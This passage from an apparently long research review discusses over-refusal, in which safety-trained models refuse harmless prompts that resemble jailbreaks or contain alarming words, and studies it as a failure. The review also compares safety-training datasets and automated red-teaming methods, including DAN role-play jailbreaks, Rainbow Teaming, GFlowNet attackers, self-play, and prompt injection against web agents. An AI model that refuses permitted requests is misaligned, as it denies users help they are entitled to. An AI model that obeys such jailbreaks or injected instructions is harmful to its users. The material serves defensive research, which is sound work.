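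The attack tests included 2,000 held-out adversarial prompts from WildJailbreak, which came from the same generator as the training data. The main outside test used Do Anything Now (DAN), a family of human-written jailbreak templates that typically tell the model to act as a character without rules. Jiang and colleagues combined known templates with requests from HarmBench and sampled 300 of the resulting prompts. They also tested HarmBench's undisguised requests, and used HarmBench's classifier to determine whether each attack succeeded.

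The over-refusal test used 250 adversarial harmless prompts from WildJailbreak and the 250 harmless prompts in XSTest. GPT-4 judged whether the model had refused. All figures are percentages, and lower is better in every column.

| Safety data added | ASR: WildJailbreak attacks | ASR: DAN | ASR: HarmBench | Refusals: WildJailbreak harmless | Refusals: XSTest harmless |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.0 | 66.0 | 59.1 | 0.8 | 8.4 |
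| All four parts | 1.7 | 14.0 | 3.1 | 1.6 | 8.8 |
| Direct only | 57.5 | 43.7 | 1.9 | 1.2 | 6.4 |
| Direct harmful only | 58.2 | 49.3 | 5.0 | 2.0 | 10.4 |
| Adversarial only | 2.5 | 16.0 | 20.8 | 2.8 | 6.8 |
| Adversarial harmful only | 1.0 | 44.3 | 32.1 | 54.8 | 7.2 |
| Both harmful parts | 0.2 | 36.7 | 5.7 | 54.4 | 10.0 |

Training on the full dataset greatly improved safety without an obvious loss of general ability. The model's score on MT-Bench, a conversation test graded out of 10, rose from 5.84 to 6.29, while its win rate on AlpacaEval, an instruction-following test, fell from 75.9% to 74.6%.

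### Near-perfect on familiar attacks, weak on others

The model trained only on adversarial harmful prompts shows how misleading a same-generator test can be. It failed on 1.0% of the held-out WildJailbreak attacks but on 44.3% of the DAN prompts. Compared with the model that had no safety data, the relative reductions in ASR were:

(71.0 − 1.0) / 71.0 ≈ 99% on WildJailbreak attacks

(66.0 − 44.3) / 66.0 ≈ 33% on DAN prompts

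Training on the two direct parts reduced the DAN rate by about the same proportion, 34%, although that model still failed on more than half of the WildJailbreak attacks. So when the training data contained no disguised harmless prompts, 50,000 disguised attacks gave no more protection against the human-written DAN templates than plain requests did.

Adding these harmless prompts cut the DAN rate from 44.3% to 16.0%, while the rate on WildJailbreak's own attacks rose slightly, from 1.0% to 2.5%. When Jiang and colleagues added both harmless parts to both harmful parts, the DAN rate also fell, from 36.7% to 14.0%, and the WildJailbreak rate rose from 0.2% to 1.7%. A developer who tested only on attacks from the same generator would have picked the model trained on both harmful parts as the safest, though it was more than twice as vulnerable to DAN as the model trained on the full dataset.

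Disguised training data therefore helped much more when the training set also included harmless examples. Without them, switching from direct to adversarial prompts lowered the DAN rate from 49.3% to 44.3%, a difference of five points with a 95% interval from about −3 to +13. With harmless examples in both sets, the same switch lowered the rate from 43.7% to 16.0%, a difference of 28 points with an interval from about 21 to 35. The true intervals are somewhat wider because the same templates and requests recur across the DAN prompts, but not wide enough to change this conclusion.

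The model may have learned a shortcut. When every long prompt full of role play and odd instructions comes with a refusal, a model can lower its loss by recognising the style of the pipeline that produced them. DAN templates have different authors and a different style, so the shortcut often fails on them. Once half the prompts in the pipeline's style are harmless and have helpful answers, style no longer predicts the right response, and the model has to identify the actual request. Consistent with this, the model trained on adversarial harmful prompts alone refused 54.8% of the harmless prompts in the same style, compared with 2.8% when the training set also included adversarial harmless prompts. But the model trained only on harmful prompts must also have learned something about content, since it answered nearly half of the harmless prompts and almost never failed to refuse the harmful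 ones.

Jiang and colleagues conclude only that training on harmful data alone leads to over-refusal. They do not discuss why harmless examples made the DAN attacks less successful, and their scores are consistent with a different mechanism. The classifier counts an attack as successful only if the response supplies the harmful content. A model trained to answer strange but harmless prompts may respond to a DAN template in character without giving anything dangerous, which would lower the ASR without any increase in refusals.

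### Runs of equal size

Leaving out parts of WildJailbreak also makes the training set smaller. The full mixture has 200,000 safety examples, the direct and adversarial sets about 100,000 each, and a single part only 50,000. Some of the differences in the main table could therefore come from the amount of training data. For example, adding the adversarial harmless prompts doubled the number of examples and also made them more varied.

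Another series of runs helps to separate these effects. Jiang and colleagues halved the general data to 150,000 examples and added equal numbers of safety examples from the full dataset, from the two direct parts or from the two adversarial parts. Each of these sets was a mixture of harmful and harmless prompts. The ASR on DAN, in per cent, was as follows:

| Safety examples | All four parts | Direct only | Adversarial only |
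|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 74.7 | 74.7 | 74.7 |
| 2,000 | 33.7 | 57.7 | 42.0 |
| 10,000 | 24.7 | 53.0 | 26.3 |
| 20,000 | 23.0 | 56.0 | 25.0 |
| 40,000 | 12.3 | 41.7 | 10.3 |
| 60,000 | 14.3 | 46.3 | 10.7 |

Adversarial data outperformed direct data at every size, and 60,000 direct examples did no better on DAN than 2,000 adversarial ones. The number of examples cannot explain the effect of the harmless prompts either. With 10,000 adversarial examples, half of them harmless, the DAN failure rate was 26.3%, compared with 44.3% for the earlier model trained on 50,000 harmful ones. These models come from two series with different amounts of general data, but the one with fewer safety examples started from a higher failure rate.

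The first 2,000 examples brought the largest gain. With the full mixture, they more than halved the DAN rate and cut the rate on WildJailbreak's own attacks from 72.5% to 9.5%. The next 58,000 more than halved the remaining DAN rate. Most rows are single runs, so the small reversals between neighbouring dataset sizes probably mean little.

### Plain requests and simple templates

Training on disguised attacks alone left models vulnerable to plain harmful requests. The model trained on both adversarial parts failed on 20.8% of HarmBench's plain requests, a higher rate than on DAN prompts, which wrap HarmBench requests in a jailbreak. The model trained without the harmless examples failed on 32.1% of the plain requests. The models that Zheng and colleagues trained on implicit prompts had a similar weakness against explicit ones.

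Direct data closed almost all of the gap. The HarmBench rate was 1.9% with the two direct parts and 3.1% with the full dataset, a negligible difference of three versus five failures among 159 prompts. These prompts are only the standard section of HarmBench. When Jiang and colleagues also included requests about copyrighted text and requests with a passage of context, the full dataset did best, with an ASR of 9.1% against 12.8% for direct data and 25.3% for adversarial data.

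More adversarial data did not fully compensate for the lack of direct requests. In the runs of equal size, the model trained on 60,000 adversarial examples still failed on 15.7% of the standard HarmBench requests, compared with 0.6% for the model trained on direct examples and 2.5% for the one trained on a mixture of all four parts. The mixture contained only 15,000 examples from each part, yet its results came close to those of the better of the direct-only and adversarial-only models on both HarmBench and DAN. Developers therefore have little reason to choose between direct and adversarial examples when they can include both.

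Direct and adversarial data gave almost the same results in the main runs on JailbreakTrigger, a set of 400 prompts that combine harmful requests with 13 known kinds of attack. The model refused 60.0% of the prompts without safety data, 79.8% with direct data, 80.0% with adversarial data and 86.8% with the full dataset. Jiang and colleagues describe these attacks as simple templates, and learning to refuse plain requests may be enough to resist many of them. In the runs that used equal amounts of direct or adversarial data, the refusal rates were within two points of each other up to 10,000 examples. With 60,000 examples, the rate was 85.0% for adversarial data and 75.5% for direct data. Adversarial data can therefore help on this test too, but by much less than on DAN.

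### Refusals that XSTest did not detect

Of the two models trained on adversarial prompts without any harmless examples, the one trained on adversarial harmful data alone refused 54.8% of WildJailbreak's adversarial harmless prompts, and the one trained on both harmful parts refused 54.4%. Training on the full dataset reduced the rate to 1.6%, or four of 250 prompts. This supports the worry that disguised harmful examples teach models to refuse harmless prompts too, but harmless examples in the same style can remove nearly all of these refusals, at least on prompts from the same pipeline.

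XSTest alone would not have revealed the excessive refusals on adversarial harmless prompts. The model that refused 54.8% of those prompts refused 7.2% of XSTest, slightly less than the model with no safety data. Across the training mixtures, XSTest refusal rates ranged only from 6.4% to 10.4%, a difference that could be due to chance with 250 prompts. XSTest consists of short, direct questions, so a model that wrongly refuses long or theatrical prompts can still do well on it.

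Together, same-generator attacks and XSTest favour the wrong model. On these tests, training on adversarial harmful prompts alone gives a lower ASR than training on the full dataset (1.0% against 1.7%) and fewer refusals (7.2% against 8.8%). That model's failures appear only on DAN, plain HarmBench requests and harmless prompts that look like jailbreaks.

Neither refusal test is fully independent of the training data. The adversarial harmless prompts come from the same pipeline as their training counterparts, so the 1.6% may be optimistic for unusual requests from real users. Jiang and colleagues also based the direct harmless prompts on XSTest's categories, expanded with GPT-4, so the full dataset's ordinary score on XSTest is weak evidence that it avoids over-refusal in general. Other remedies, which do not rely on contrastive prompts, also need outside tests.

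### How unfamiliar the DAN prompts were

People wrote the DAN templates, but people also wrote the jailbreaks that the training data came from. One of the prompts that Jiang and colleagues took from the chat logs tells the model to respond as DAN. Such templates spread among users, so the pipeline may well have extracted tactics from the same prompts that were later used as tests.

*Tülu 3* (Lambert et al., 2024), an open recipe for training models after pretraining, gives some indication of how much such sources overlap. Lambert and colleagues searched their training data for prompts that shared long runs of text with their safety tests, and removed 5.4% of the WildChat conversations they had planned to use but only 0.7% of WildJailbreak. Rewriting apparently removes most of the copied wording, but it doesn't remove copied tactics, because WildTeaming is designed to carry tactics over into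 new prompts.

However, training directly on DAN prompts was less effective than training on WildJailbreak. Jiang and colleagues trained another model on the general data plus the collection that supplied the DAN templates. It failed on 27.3% of DAN prompts, almost twice the 14.0% achieved with WildJailbreak, and on 68.3% of the WildJailbreak attacks. The comparison is imperfect because the training responses differed too. Even so, memorised templates probably don't fully explain WildJailbreak's advantage. The DAN result is good evidence that the training carried over to unfamiliar wording, and weaker evidence that it would work against an unfamiliar tactic.

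*Adversarial Déjà Vu* (2025) approaches this problem by training on compositions of attack skills and testing on attacks that appeared later. Splitting the attacks by date prevents the pipeline from copying the test prompts, but the later attacks may still recombine older tactics. Success on such a test would support training on a wide range of skills, though a tactic with no precedent could still succeed.

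### WildJailbreak in later training recipes

Lambert and colleagues included WildJailbreak in Tülu 3 with two other safety datasets, and *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) applied the same recipe to another family of open models. In an ablation on Llama 3.1 8B, Lambert and colleagues removed all the safety data at once. The average safety score fell from 93.1 to 74.7 out of 100, while most other abilities stayed about the same. They also found that contrastive prompts helped reduce over-refusal. These results confirm that dedicated safety data still matters on a newer model, but they do not show how much WildJailbreak contributed, or how much of its effect came from its adversarial part rather than its direct part.

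An ablation of a guard model comes closer to that separation. *WildGuard* (Han et al., 2024) trained a classifier on synthetic prompts, prompts from real users and prompts written by annotators, and measured it with F1, a score that penalises both missed harm and false alarms. Removing the synthetic adversarial prompts lowered F1 by more than 8.4 points on the adversarial part of WildGuard's own test. Removing the real users' prompts lowered it by 10.3 points on ToxicChat, a collection of real conversations. Each of these two kinds of data mattered on the test that resembled it, which is a reason to doubt that synthetic adversarial prompts can replace prompts from real users.

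Some recent studies use WildJailbreak's test prompts in ways that avoid a mistake the 2024 ablation revealed. *ReSI* (2026) trains on WildJailbreak and labels its test set "in-distribution", and also tests on HarmBench and two sets of attacks from other sources. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025) trains on data from HarmBench and uses WildJailbreak's adversarial harmless prompts, together with XSTest, to measure excessive refusals.

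*Olmo 3* (2025), the report on a later family of open models, also shows why harmless look-alikes are needed. K2-V2 70B Instruct, one of the models in its comparison, scored 99.6 out of 100 on WildJailbreak's harmful prompts and 100 on DAN, but only 5.7 on WildJailbreak's harmless prompts, so it would seem almost perfectly safe if judged by attacks alone. Olmo 3's own 32-billion-parameter reasoning model improved from 25.6 to 71.7 on the harmful prompts between versions 3.0 and 3.1, while its score on the harmless ones fell from 99.7 to 92.3. Evidently, newer models can still do poorly on these prompts, and a gain on one half of the test can still come with a loss on the other.

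The 2024 ablation is still limited by the age and small number of its models. Every result comes from Llama 2 7B, except for one run with the 13-billion-parameter version, which had a DAN rate of 10.7% after training on the full dataset. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) show why the choice of base model matters in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*. They applied the Tülu 3 safety training, which includes WildJailbreak, to 75 one-billion-parameter base models, twice per model. The base models came from three training runs on each of 25 pretraining datasets.

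Chang and colleagues found that two models failed on nearly the same prompts when only the order of their post-training examples differed, with a correlation of 0.984. The correlation fell to 0.811 when the models came from different pretraining runs on the same data. Replacing the safety data with other public sets barely changed the gap between these correlations (0.178, compared with 0.175). The jailbreak template that worked best on one model also worked best on the other in 67% of pairs that shared a base model, but in only 27% of pairs from different pretraining runs on the same data.

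All of Jiang and colleagues' 7B models started from the same base, so this source of variation does not affect comparisons among them, but it does affect how far those comparisons apply to other models. Chang and colleagues found that a single model's average failure rate typically differed by 3.4 points from the average for its pretraining data. The 28-point difference on DAN is large enough that it would probably remain with a different base model, though its size might change. The two-point difference between the full dataset and the adversarial parts alone could easily disappear or reverse.

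Jiang and colleagues also stopped after supervised fine-tuning, whereas developers now usually add further stages that train on preferences or rewards. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) tracks the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 models through these stages. On the safety benchmark AILuminate, the version that answers without extended reasoning gave unsafe responses to 4.8% of prompts after supervised fine-tuning and 9.8% after the final stage. The training data changed between stages, so the cause is uncertain, but a safety gain measured right after supervised fine-tuning may be smaller in the released model.

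## Training on prompts found by automated adversarial search

WildJailbreak's pipeline filtered prompts for relevance and risk but did not check whether a model failed on them. Adversarial search adds this check. A generator, usually a language model, proposes a prompt, the target model answers it, and a judge scores the answer. The search keeps the prompts that cause failures and often uses them to generate new ones. Developers then pair the collected prompts with refusals and fine-tune the target on these pairs. Zheng and colleagues used a simple version of this loop to produce StealthGraph's hardest prompts.

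A developer can run the loop once or repeat it on the improved model. In the most elaborate version, called co-evolution or self-play, the attacker and the defender both learn throughout training.

Automated search selects prompts that elicit harmful responses, whether or not the prompts are subtle. *Learning diverse attacks on large language models for robust red-teaming* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2024) includes a high-scoring prompt that openly asks for a plan to disrupt a pharmacy's work. If training on searched prompts makes a model more robust, that is therefore evidence that training on a model's own failures helps, but only sometimes evidence that training on hidden intent helps.

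### One round of search

In *Rainbow Teaming*, Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues (2024) searched for failures of Llama 2-chat 7B, an open model with safety training. They filled a grid of 100 cells, one for each combination of ten risk categories and ten attack styles. In each iteration, a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model takes a prompt from one cell and rewrites it to fit another. Llama 2-chat 7B answers the new prompt, and a judge compares this answer with the one produced by the cell's current prompt. The new prompt replaces the current one if its answer is more harmful. After 2,000 iterations, about 92% of the prompts in a grid drew harmful answers.

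The researchers produced 15 grids and fine-tuned the target model on refusals to the 1,200 prompts in 12 of them. They then ran three tests on the model. GPT-4 judged the first two, and the guard model Llama Guard judged the third. Attack success rates (ASRs) are in per cent.

| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 300 prompts from the other three grids | 92 | 0.3 |
| A new run of the same search | 92 | 39 |
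| PAIR, a different search method | 14 | 0 |

The 0.3% came from an easy test, because the training set already held 12 prompts that the same rewriting model had aimed at each combination of risk and style in the test grids. The new run was harder because it could search for weaknesses that remained after the fine-tuning. In that run, a persistent attacker could still fill 39% of the grid. The second run used the same categories, styles and models, so it is still a same-generator test, but it is much more informative than the test on leftover prompts.

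PAIR refines attacks separately for each harmful request, so it tests whether the gain carries over to another method. The drop to zero is encouraging, but PAIR had little success even before the fine-tuning. When PAIR used Rainbow Teaming's rewriting model, Llama Guard counted 14 successful prompts, covering 11 of the benchmark's 100 harmful behaviours. The benchmark's own classifier counted only one.

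The training set contained no harmless prompts. A helpfulness score from a reward model fell from 0.518 to 0.513, and scores in school mathematics and general knowledge fell by less than one point, but none of these scores measures over-refusal. Samvelyan and colleagues did not train a comparison model on 1,200 plain requests, so their experiment cannot show how much the search itself contributed.

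### Why searches collapse onto a few prompts

A search that rewards only success tends to produce many versions of one attack. Lee and colleagues trained a small model to write attack prompts against Gemma-2b-it, an open model from Google. They used reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model to increase its average reward. The trained model succeeded 98% of the time by writing almost the same prompt repeatedly. That prompt also worked on Mistral-7B, but on none of nine other models.

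If one prompt earns a reward of 0.9 and another 0.8, a generator trained to maximize average reward does best by writing only the first. A bonus for novelty can make the generator favor new prompts too strongly over effective ones. The generator that Lee and colleagues trained with such a bonus never caused a failure in Gemma-2b-it.

Their own method uses a generative flow network (GFlowNet), which learns to write each prompt with a probability proportional to its reward. In simplified notation, the reward for a prompt x is:

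R(x) = T(x)^(1/β) · F(x)^(1/γ)

T(x) is the average of the judge's estimated probabilities that the target's answers are toxic, and F(x) is the probability that an ordinary language model assigns to the prompt, which penalises gibberish. The constants β and γ control how strongly the generator prefers high values of T and F respectively. With β = 0.1, as in the experiments, two prompts with equal F but with T = 0.9 and T = 0.8 have rewards in the ratio (0.9/0.8)^10 ≈ 3.2. The generator should then write the second prompt about a third as often as the first, whereas a generator trained only to maximise reward would never write it.

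The GFlowNet alone succeeded 11.6% of the time against Gemma-2b-it. Lee and colleagues therefore collected the successful prompts from its training and trained a fresh copy of the generator to imitate them, giving each equal weight. This second stage, which they call smoothing, raised the success rate to 85.2% while keeping the prompts varied.

Rainbow Teaming counters collapse with its grid and a filter that rejects rewrites too similar to their source. Removing the filter raised the attack success rate from 92% to 99%, but it also raised a measure of shared wording among the prompts from 0.42 to 0.79. A slightly less successful search can therefore yield a much more varied training set. The grid, however, enforces variety only across the categories its designers chose.

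### Equal numbers of searched and plain prompts

Lee and colleagues come close to comparing searched and plain datasets of equal size, which would test whether search makes better training data. They took 1,024 prompts from each of six generators and fine-tuned a separate copy of Gemma-2b-it on refusals to each set. Four of the generators came from searches. The other two imitated openly harmful prompts from public datasets, including AdvBench. One of these two was trained on about 3,000 of the public prompts, and the other was given five examples at a time.

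The table gives the percentage of toxic answers, averaged over five runs. It omits the generator with the novelty bonus because that generator's row in the published table largely repeats the figures for the model before fine-tuning.

| Source of the 1,024 training prompts | Attacks: five-example imitator | Attacks: GFlowNet | Attacks: GFlowNet with smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 18.3 | 11.6 | 85.2 |
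| Imitator trained on public prompts | 18.5 | 11.9 | 92.3 |
| Five-example imitator | 15.2 | 10.8 | 82.5 |
| Reinforcement learning | 17.2 | 11.1 | 81.1 |
| GFlowNet | 17.7 | 11.1 | 88.1 |
| GFlowNet with smoothing | 1.7 | 0.7 | 3.8 |

Only the last training set helped much. The drop from 85.2% to 3.8% was measured on prompts from the same generator that produced the training prompts, and the plain GFlowNet is the first stage of the same method. The result for the five-example imitator is more interesting because training on prompts from the smoothed search reduced toxic answers to the imitator's prompts to 1.7%, while training on the imitator's own prompts reduced them only to 15.2%. An appendix gives the starting rate as 26.7% instead of 18.3%, but this would not change the ranking.

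The likely reason is that Gemma-2b-it already refused most of the plain prompts. At a failure rate of 18.3%, about 187 of the 1,024 imitated prompts would have exposed a failure, compared with about 872 from the smoothed search. Training a model on prompts it already refuses teaches it little. Variety also seems to matter. Nearly all the prompts from reinforcement learning caused failures, but they were almost identical, and training on them barely helped. The GFlowNet's prompts were varied, but most didn't cause failures, and training on them barely helped either.

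This explanation suggests a simpler alternative that the experiment did not test. At a failure rate of 18.3%, a developer could find 872 prompts that make the model fail by screening fewer than 5,000 imitated prompts. If training on those 872 gave the same protection, the benefit would come from selecting failures, and an elaborate search would be unnecessary. The comparison also depends on the starting model. In the StealthGraph experiment, 200 plain refusals from AdvBench were very effective because the model had no safety training and failed on most harmful prompts.

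The test attacks are not independent either, because all the generators were versions of GPT-2 and drew on the same public prompts. The fine-tuned model's scores on six general benchmarks changed by about one point at most, but Lee and colleagues did not measure over-refusal. Since the training contained only refusals, some of the improvement could come from a greater tendency to refuse any prompt, harmful or not.

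### Attackers that learn during training

If the search runs only once, the model trains on failures of an earlier version of itself. In *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), the search continues as the model changes. One language model plays both attacker and defender. The attacker rewrites a seed prompt, the defender answers it, and a guard model judges the exchange. The defender earns a reward for safe answers to harmful prompts and helpful answers to harmless ones, and the attacker earns the opposite reward. The attacker can therefore also earn a reward by making a harmless request look so suspicious that the defender refuses it.

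Liu and colleagues prove that the defender is safe against every prompt if the game reaches a Nash equilibrium, a state in which neither player can do better by changing only its own strategy. If some prompt drew an unsafe answer, the attacker could send it every time, and the defender would do better by refusing everything. They acknowledge that the proof does not show that training reaches such a state. The proof also defines "safe" by the judge's verdict, so a harmful answer that the judge misses would count as safe.

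The experiment compares self-play with training on plain data. Both methods started from 26,000 direct prompts in WildJailbreak, half harmful and half harmless. In the plain condition, the defender trained with rewards on the unchanged prompts. In self-play, the attacker rewrote half of the harmful prompts and half of the harmless ones. Some runs also trained on general instructions to preserve conversational ability. The table shows results in per cent for Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, an open model that already had safety training. Lower is better in the first three columns, and higher is better in the others.

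| Training | ASR: WildJailbreak | ASR: DAN | ASR: HarmBench with jailbreaks | Harmless WildJailbreak prompts answered | Harmless XSTest prompts answered | AlpacaEval win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 74.2 | 21.7 | 13.1 | 99.2 | 95.6 | 36.9 |
| Plain | 51.4 | 12.2 | 8.3 | 98.3 | 96.8 | 22.5 |
| Self-play | 27.2 | 4.0 | 4.6 | 95.5 | 97.1 | 21.0 |
| Plain + general | 50.5 | 10.4 | 8.4 | 98.8 | 96.9 | 35.5 |
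| Self-play + general | 37.2 | 10.6 | 6.4 | 96.9 | 96.3 | 38.1 |

When the training data included no general instructions, self-play clearly beat plain training on all three kinds of attack, but both models lost much of their conversational ability. After general instructions were added, self-play still led by 13 points on WildJailbreak and two on HarmBench, but no longer led on DAN. WildJailbreak is the least independent of these tests because it also supplied the seeds for training. In a practically useful model, the advantage of self-play on prompts from other sources is therefore smaller than the first comparison suggests.

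The plain and self-play runs used the same seeds, but self-play produced about 50% more training samples and took 44 to 48% longer. The extra samples probably came from the attacker's turns, since the shared model learns from both roles. The comparison also lacked a run with a fixed set of disguised prompts. Tactic composition had already been effective in the WildJailbreak ablation, so the self-play gain may come partly from training on disguised prompts rather than from the attacker adapting.

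Liu and colleagues also attacked the finished models with methods not used in training. For the 14-billion-parameter model, self-play with general instructions reduced PAIR's ASR from 21.8% to 10.8% and reduced the ASR of AutoDAN, another automated attack, from 17.0% to 10.5%. X-Teaming, which spreads an attack over several turns, still succeeded 66% of the time, down from 76%. Because these tests used different judges from those used in training, they are good evidence that self-play improves on the starting model. However, the tests did not include a plain-trained model for comparison.

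How often models refused harmless prompts after self-play depended strongly on the starting model. After self-play with general instructions, the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model still answered 96.9% of WildJailbreak's harmless prompts. A version of Llama 3.1 8B whose safety training had been removed answered 99.2% of them before self-play and 80.6% afterwards, although half its training seeds were harmless.

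Training the defender alongside the attacker can also keep attacks varied, because an attack stops working once the defender has learned to resist it. When Liu and colleagues trained the attacker against a fixed defender, 86.3% of its attacks used a single tactic. In self-play, no tactic exceeded 30%. However, *Learning to Attack and Defend* (2026) reports that training both sides with a common reinforcement learning algorithm tended to reduce the variety of attacks. *DACE* (2026) reports that the defender can forget how to resist earlier attacks as the attacker moves on to new ones. *MAGIC* (2026) alternates between training the attacker and the defender, keeping the other frozen, and mixes equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts to protect general ability.

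### Self-play for agents

For agents, this research has focused on indirect prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a web page, email or file that the agent reads. The user's request is harmless, so the agent should ignore the hidden instructions and finish the task. An agent that stops whenever it sees something suspicious would also fail.

In *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Model Agent Safety*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) trained web agents based on Gemma 3 12B and Qwen3 14B against an attacker that tried to make them leak private information. Both sides first learned from the successful episodes in a set of 10,000 demonstrations. During self-play, the agent faced attackers drawn at random from all earlier training stages, to keep it from forgetting old defences. The attacker always faced the newest agent, which encouraged new attacks.

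On unseen web tasks, the final attacker succeeded 55% of the time against the original Gemma model and 34% against the fully trained agent. It succeeded 48% of the time against a version trained without adversarial learning, so some of the improvement came from the rest of the training. The rate was 39% for an agent trained on attacks from a separate evolutionary search and 41% for one trained without the store of earlier attackers. The final attacker came from the same search used to train the full agent, so these results favour that agent. When an untrained Gemma model wrote the attacks, the success rate fell only from 9% to 6%.

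The agent also completed more tasks when no attack was present, 56% compared with 38% before training. The version trained without adversarial learning completed 59%, so adversarial learning probably reduced the improvement only slightly. The comparison did not include an agent trained on an equal number of plain injections.

Newer methods change what the attacker can do or how the defender is trained. *AgentSafeEvo* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) lets the attacker construct whole tasks that expose unsafe tool use, instead of only planting instructions. *AdvSim2Real* (2026) stores old attacks and replays them against the current agent. *CoER* (2026) adds imitation training after self-play to fix remaining weaknesses.

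*CoDeL* (2026) tests a co-evolved agent on attacks that adapt to its defences. In one suite, these attacks succeeded 8.1% of the time, compared with 18.9% against the best alternative defence. Both the suite and the training used tasks from AgentDojo, a public agent benchmark, so this tested new attacks in a familiar environment.

OpenAI applied self-play on a much larger scale to a production model. In *GPT-Red*, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) trained an attacker with about as much computing power as OpenAI used for reinforcement learning on its recent GPT-5 models. They found that an attacker trained against a single defender often settled on a narrow class of attacks. Training against several defenders with different weaknesses rewarded the attacker for adapting its approach to each.

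A smaller controlled experiment compared defenders trained against a learning attacker with defenders trained against one of two fixed attackers. Only one of the fixed attackers could query the defender and refine its attacks. Training against the learning attacker produced the most robust defender on held-out tests of direct prompt injection, in which the user tries to override the developer's instructions. This result is better evidence for an adaptive search than a comparison with the untrained model would be, because the fixed attackers also supplied machine-written attacks.

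Wallace and colleagues trained GPT-5.6 on the less successful half of a set of GPT-Red's attacks and tested it on the more successful half. They also held out for testing one dataset from each area of agent work, such as web search, and the whole area of agentic coding. GPT-5.6 resisted between just over 50% and 89% of the attacks, depending on the test. Faulty labels or rewards may explain some of the failures, but the lower results are still well short of full resistance. When GPT-Red attacked GPT-5.6 afresh in scenarios from an outside competition, its ASR was below 4%, though this tested the model against the same attacker that had supplied the training data. Earlier models were more vulnerable, but they also differed from GPT-5.6 in other ways, so the improvement cannot be attributed to training on GPT-Red's attacks alone.

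## What subtle training data does to harmless requests

Both Samvelyan and colleagues and Lee and colleagues trained on refusals alone and did not measure over-refusal. This matters more with subtle data, because harmful requests then differ from harmless ones only in their purpose or consequences, and the text may reveal neither. *OR-Bench* (Cui, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a shopkeeper who asks which shoplifting methods to look out for. A thief could ask nearly the same question, so a model trained to refuse the thief may also refuse the shopkeeper.

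Caricatured data cause over-refusal by another route. If "kill" appears in training only in requests that the model must refuse, the model may also refuse to explain how to kill a Python process, which just means stopping a program. The two kinds of data should therefore lead to different errors:

| Training data | Harmless requests the model may refuse | Harmful requests it may answer | Tests that would catch the wrong refusals |
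|---|---|---|---|
| Caricatured | Those with alarming words | Intent-stripped prompts | Harmless questions built around such words |
| Subtle | Those on similar topics or in a similar style, even if mildly worded | Blunt requests, if training left them out | Legitimate questions from the same fields, and harmless prompts with suspicious framing |

### Why correct labels do not prevent wrong refusals

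Models can refuse harmless look-alikes even when the training set includes such prompts with helpful answers. Chen, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models*, trace this to a side effect of training on harmful prompts. For a harmless look-alike x, they define a margin that is higher when the model leans more towards refusing:

m(x) = log p(refusal | x) − log p(helpful answer | x)

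Training moves the model's parameters against the gradient, the direction in which the loss rises fastest. Let ḡ be the average gradient from the harmful prompts and η the step size. One training step on those prompts then changes the margin by approximately:

Δm ≈ η × (g_refuse − g_help) · ḡ

Here g_refuse and g_help are the gradients for teaching the model to refuse x and to answer it, and the dot is the inner product, which is positive when two vectors point in broadly the same direction. If ḡ has a larger inner product with g_refuse than with g_help, each step on the harmful prompts also pushes the model towards refusing x, even though x is labelled as a request to answer.

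Chen and colleagues found this imbalance in Llama-2-7B-Chat. The gradients from different harmful prompts were also similar, so their push towards refusal could add up, while the gradients from harmless look-alikes pointed in many directions. The model's representations of the two groups were visibly separate at layer 13 but overlapped more in deeper layers.

They did not compare caricatured prompts with subtle ones. The formula suggests that subtle prompts should affect harmless requests more, because a harmful prompt that reads like a harmless one should produce a gradient closer to g_refuse for that harmless prompt. Results from Xue and colleagues fit this account. The model that refused 71.37% of the requests they had cleaned of harm refused only 45.38% of the loosest paraphrases, so refusals became rarer as the wording moved away from the harmful originals.

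### XSTest and alarming words

The usual test for over-refusal is *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023). It has 250 harmless questions, 25 in each of ten types. Some types use figures of speech, such as "killing time", or words with two meanings. Others mention violence against a harmless target or inside a video game, ask for definitions, or request private details of fictional characters. The test also has 200 harmful questions, made by slightly editing the harmless ones, to catch models that answer every question.

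The 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model, with its original system prompt, fully refused 38% of the harmless questions and partially refused another 21.6%. Without the system prompt, the figures were 14% and 15.6%. Röttger and colleagues attribute these errors to lexical overfitting, in which the model reacts to certain words instead of the whole sentence. They suspect that words such as "killing" appeared mostly in harmful examples during safety training, but they could not check this because Meta had not published the data. Kim and Kim's experiment tying refusal to single words shows that fine-tuning can create such a link.

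XSTest is better at finding faults than at ruling them out. Röttger and colleagues warn that a good result does not demonstrate a general strength, since every prompt is a short English question. Newer models also do well on XSTest. In August 2026, Jordan (*Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*) gave six production models 7,664 prompts from ten public collections and found the classic over-refusal tests close to saturated.

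XSTest can still expose errors that ordinary benchmarks miss. In *Beyond the Prompt* (2026), two jailbreak defences kept refusals below 1% on science, mathematics and programming tasks but raised the refusal rate on XSTest by about 8 and 16 percentage points. A sharp rise in XSTest refusals is therefore a clear warning, but a low refusal rate there is weak evidence that a model will answer harmless requests that look suspicious for reasons other than their vocabulary. The WildJailbreak model that refused 54.8% of harmless prompts written in the style of jailbreaks had an ordinary XSTest score.

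A harmless request can seem suspicious without containing alarming words. *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* (2026) reports that small models refused more harmless requests when the user invoked legal authority, and cites a cybersecurity study in which stating that the user had authorisation also increased refusals. This may be because jailbreaks often claim authority too, so training a model to refuse them could also make it refuse harmless requests that make the same claim. XSTest has no prompt type for such requests.

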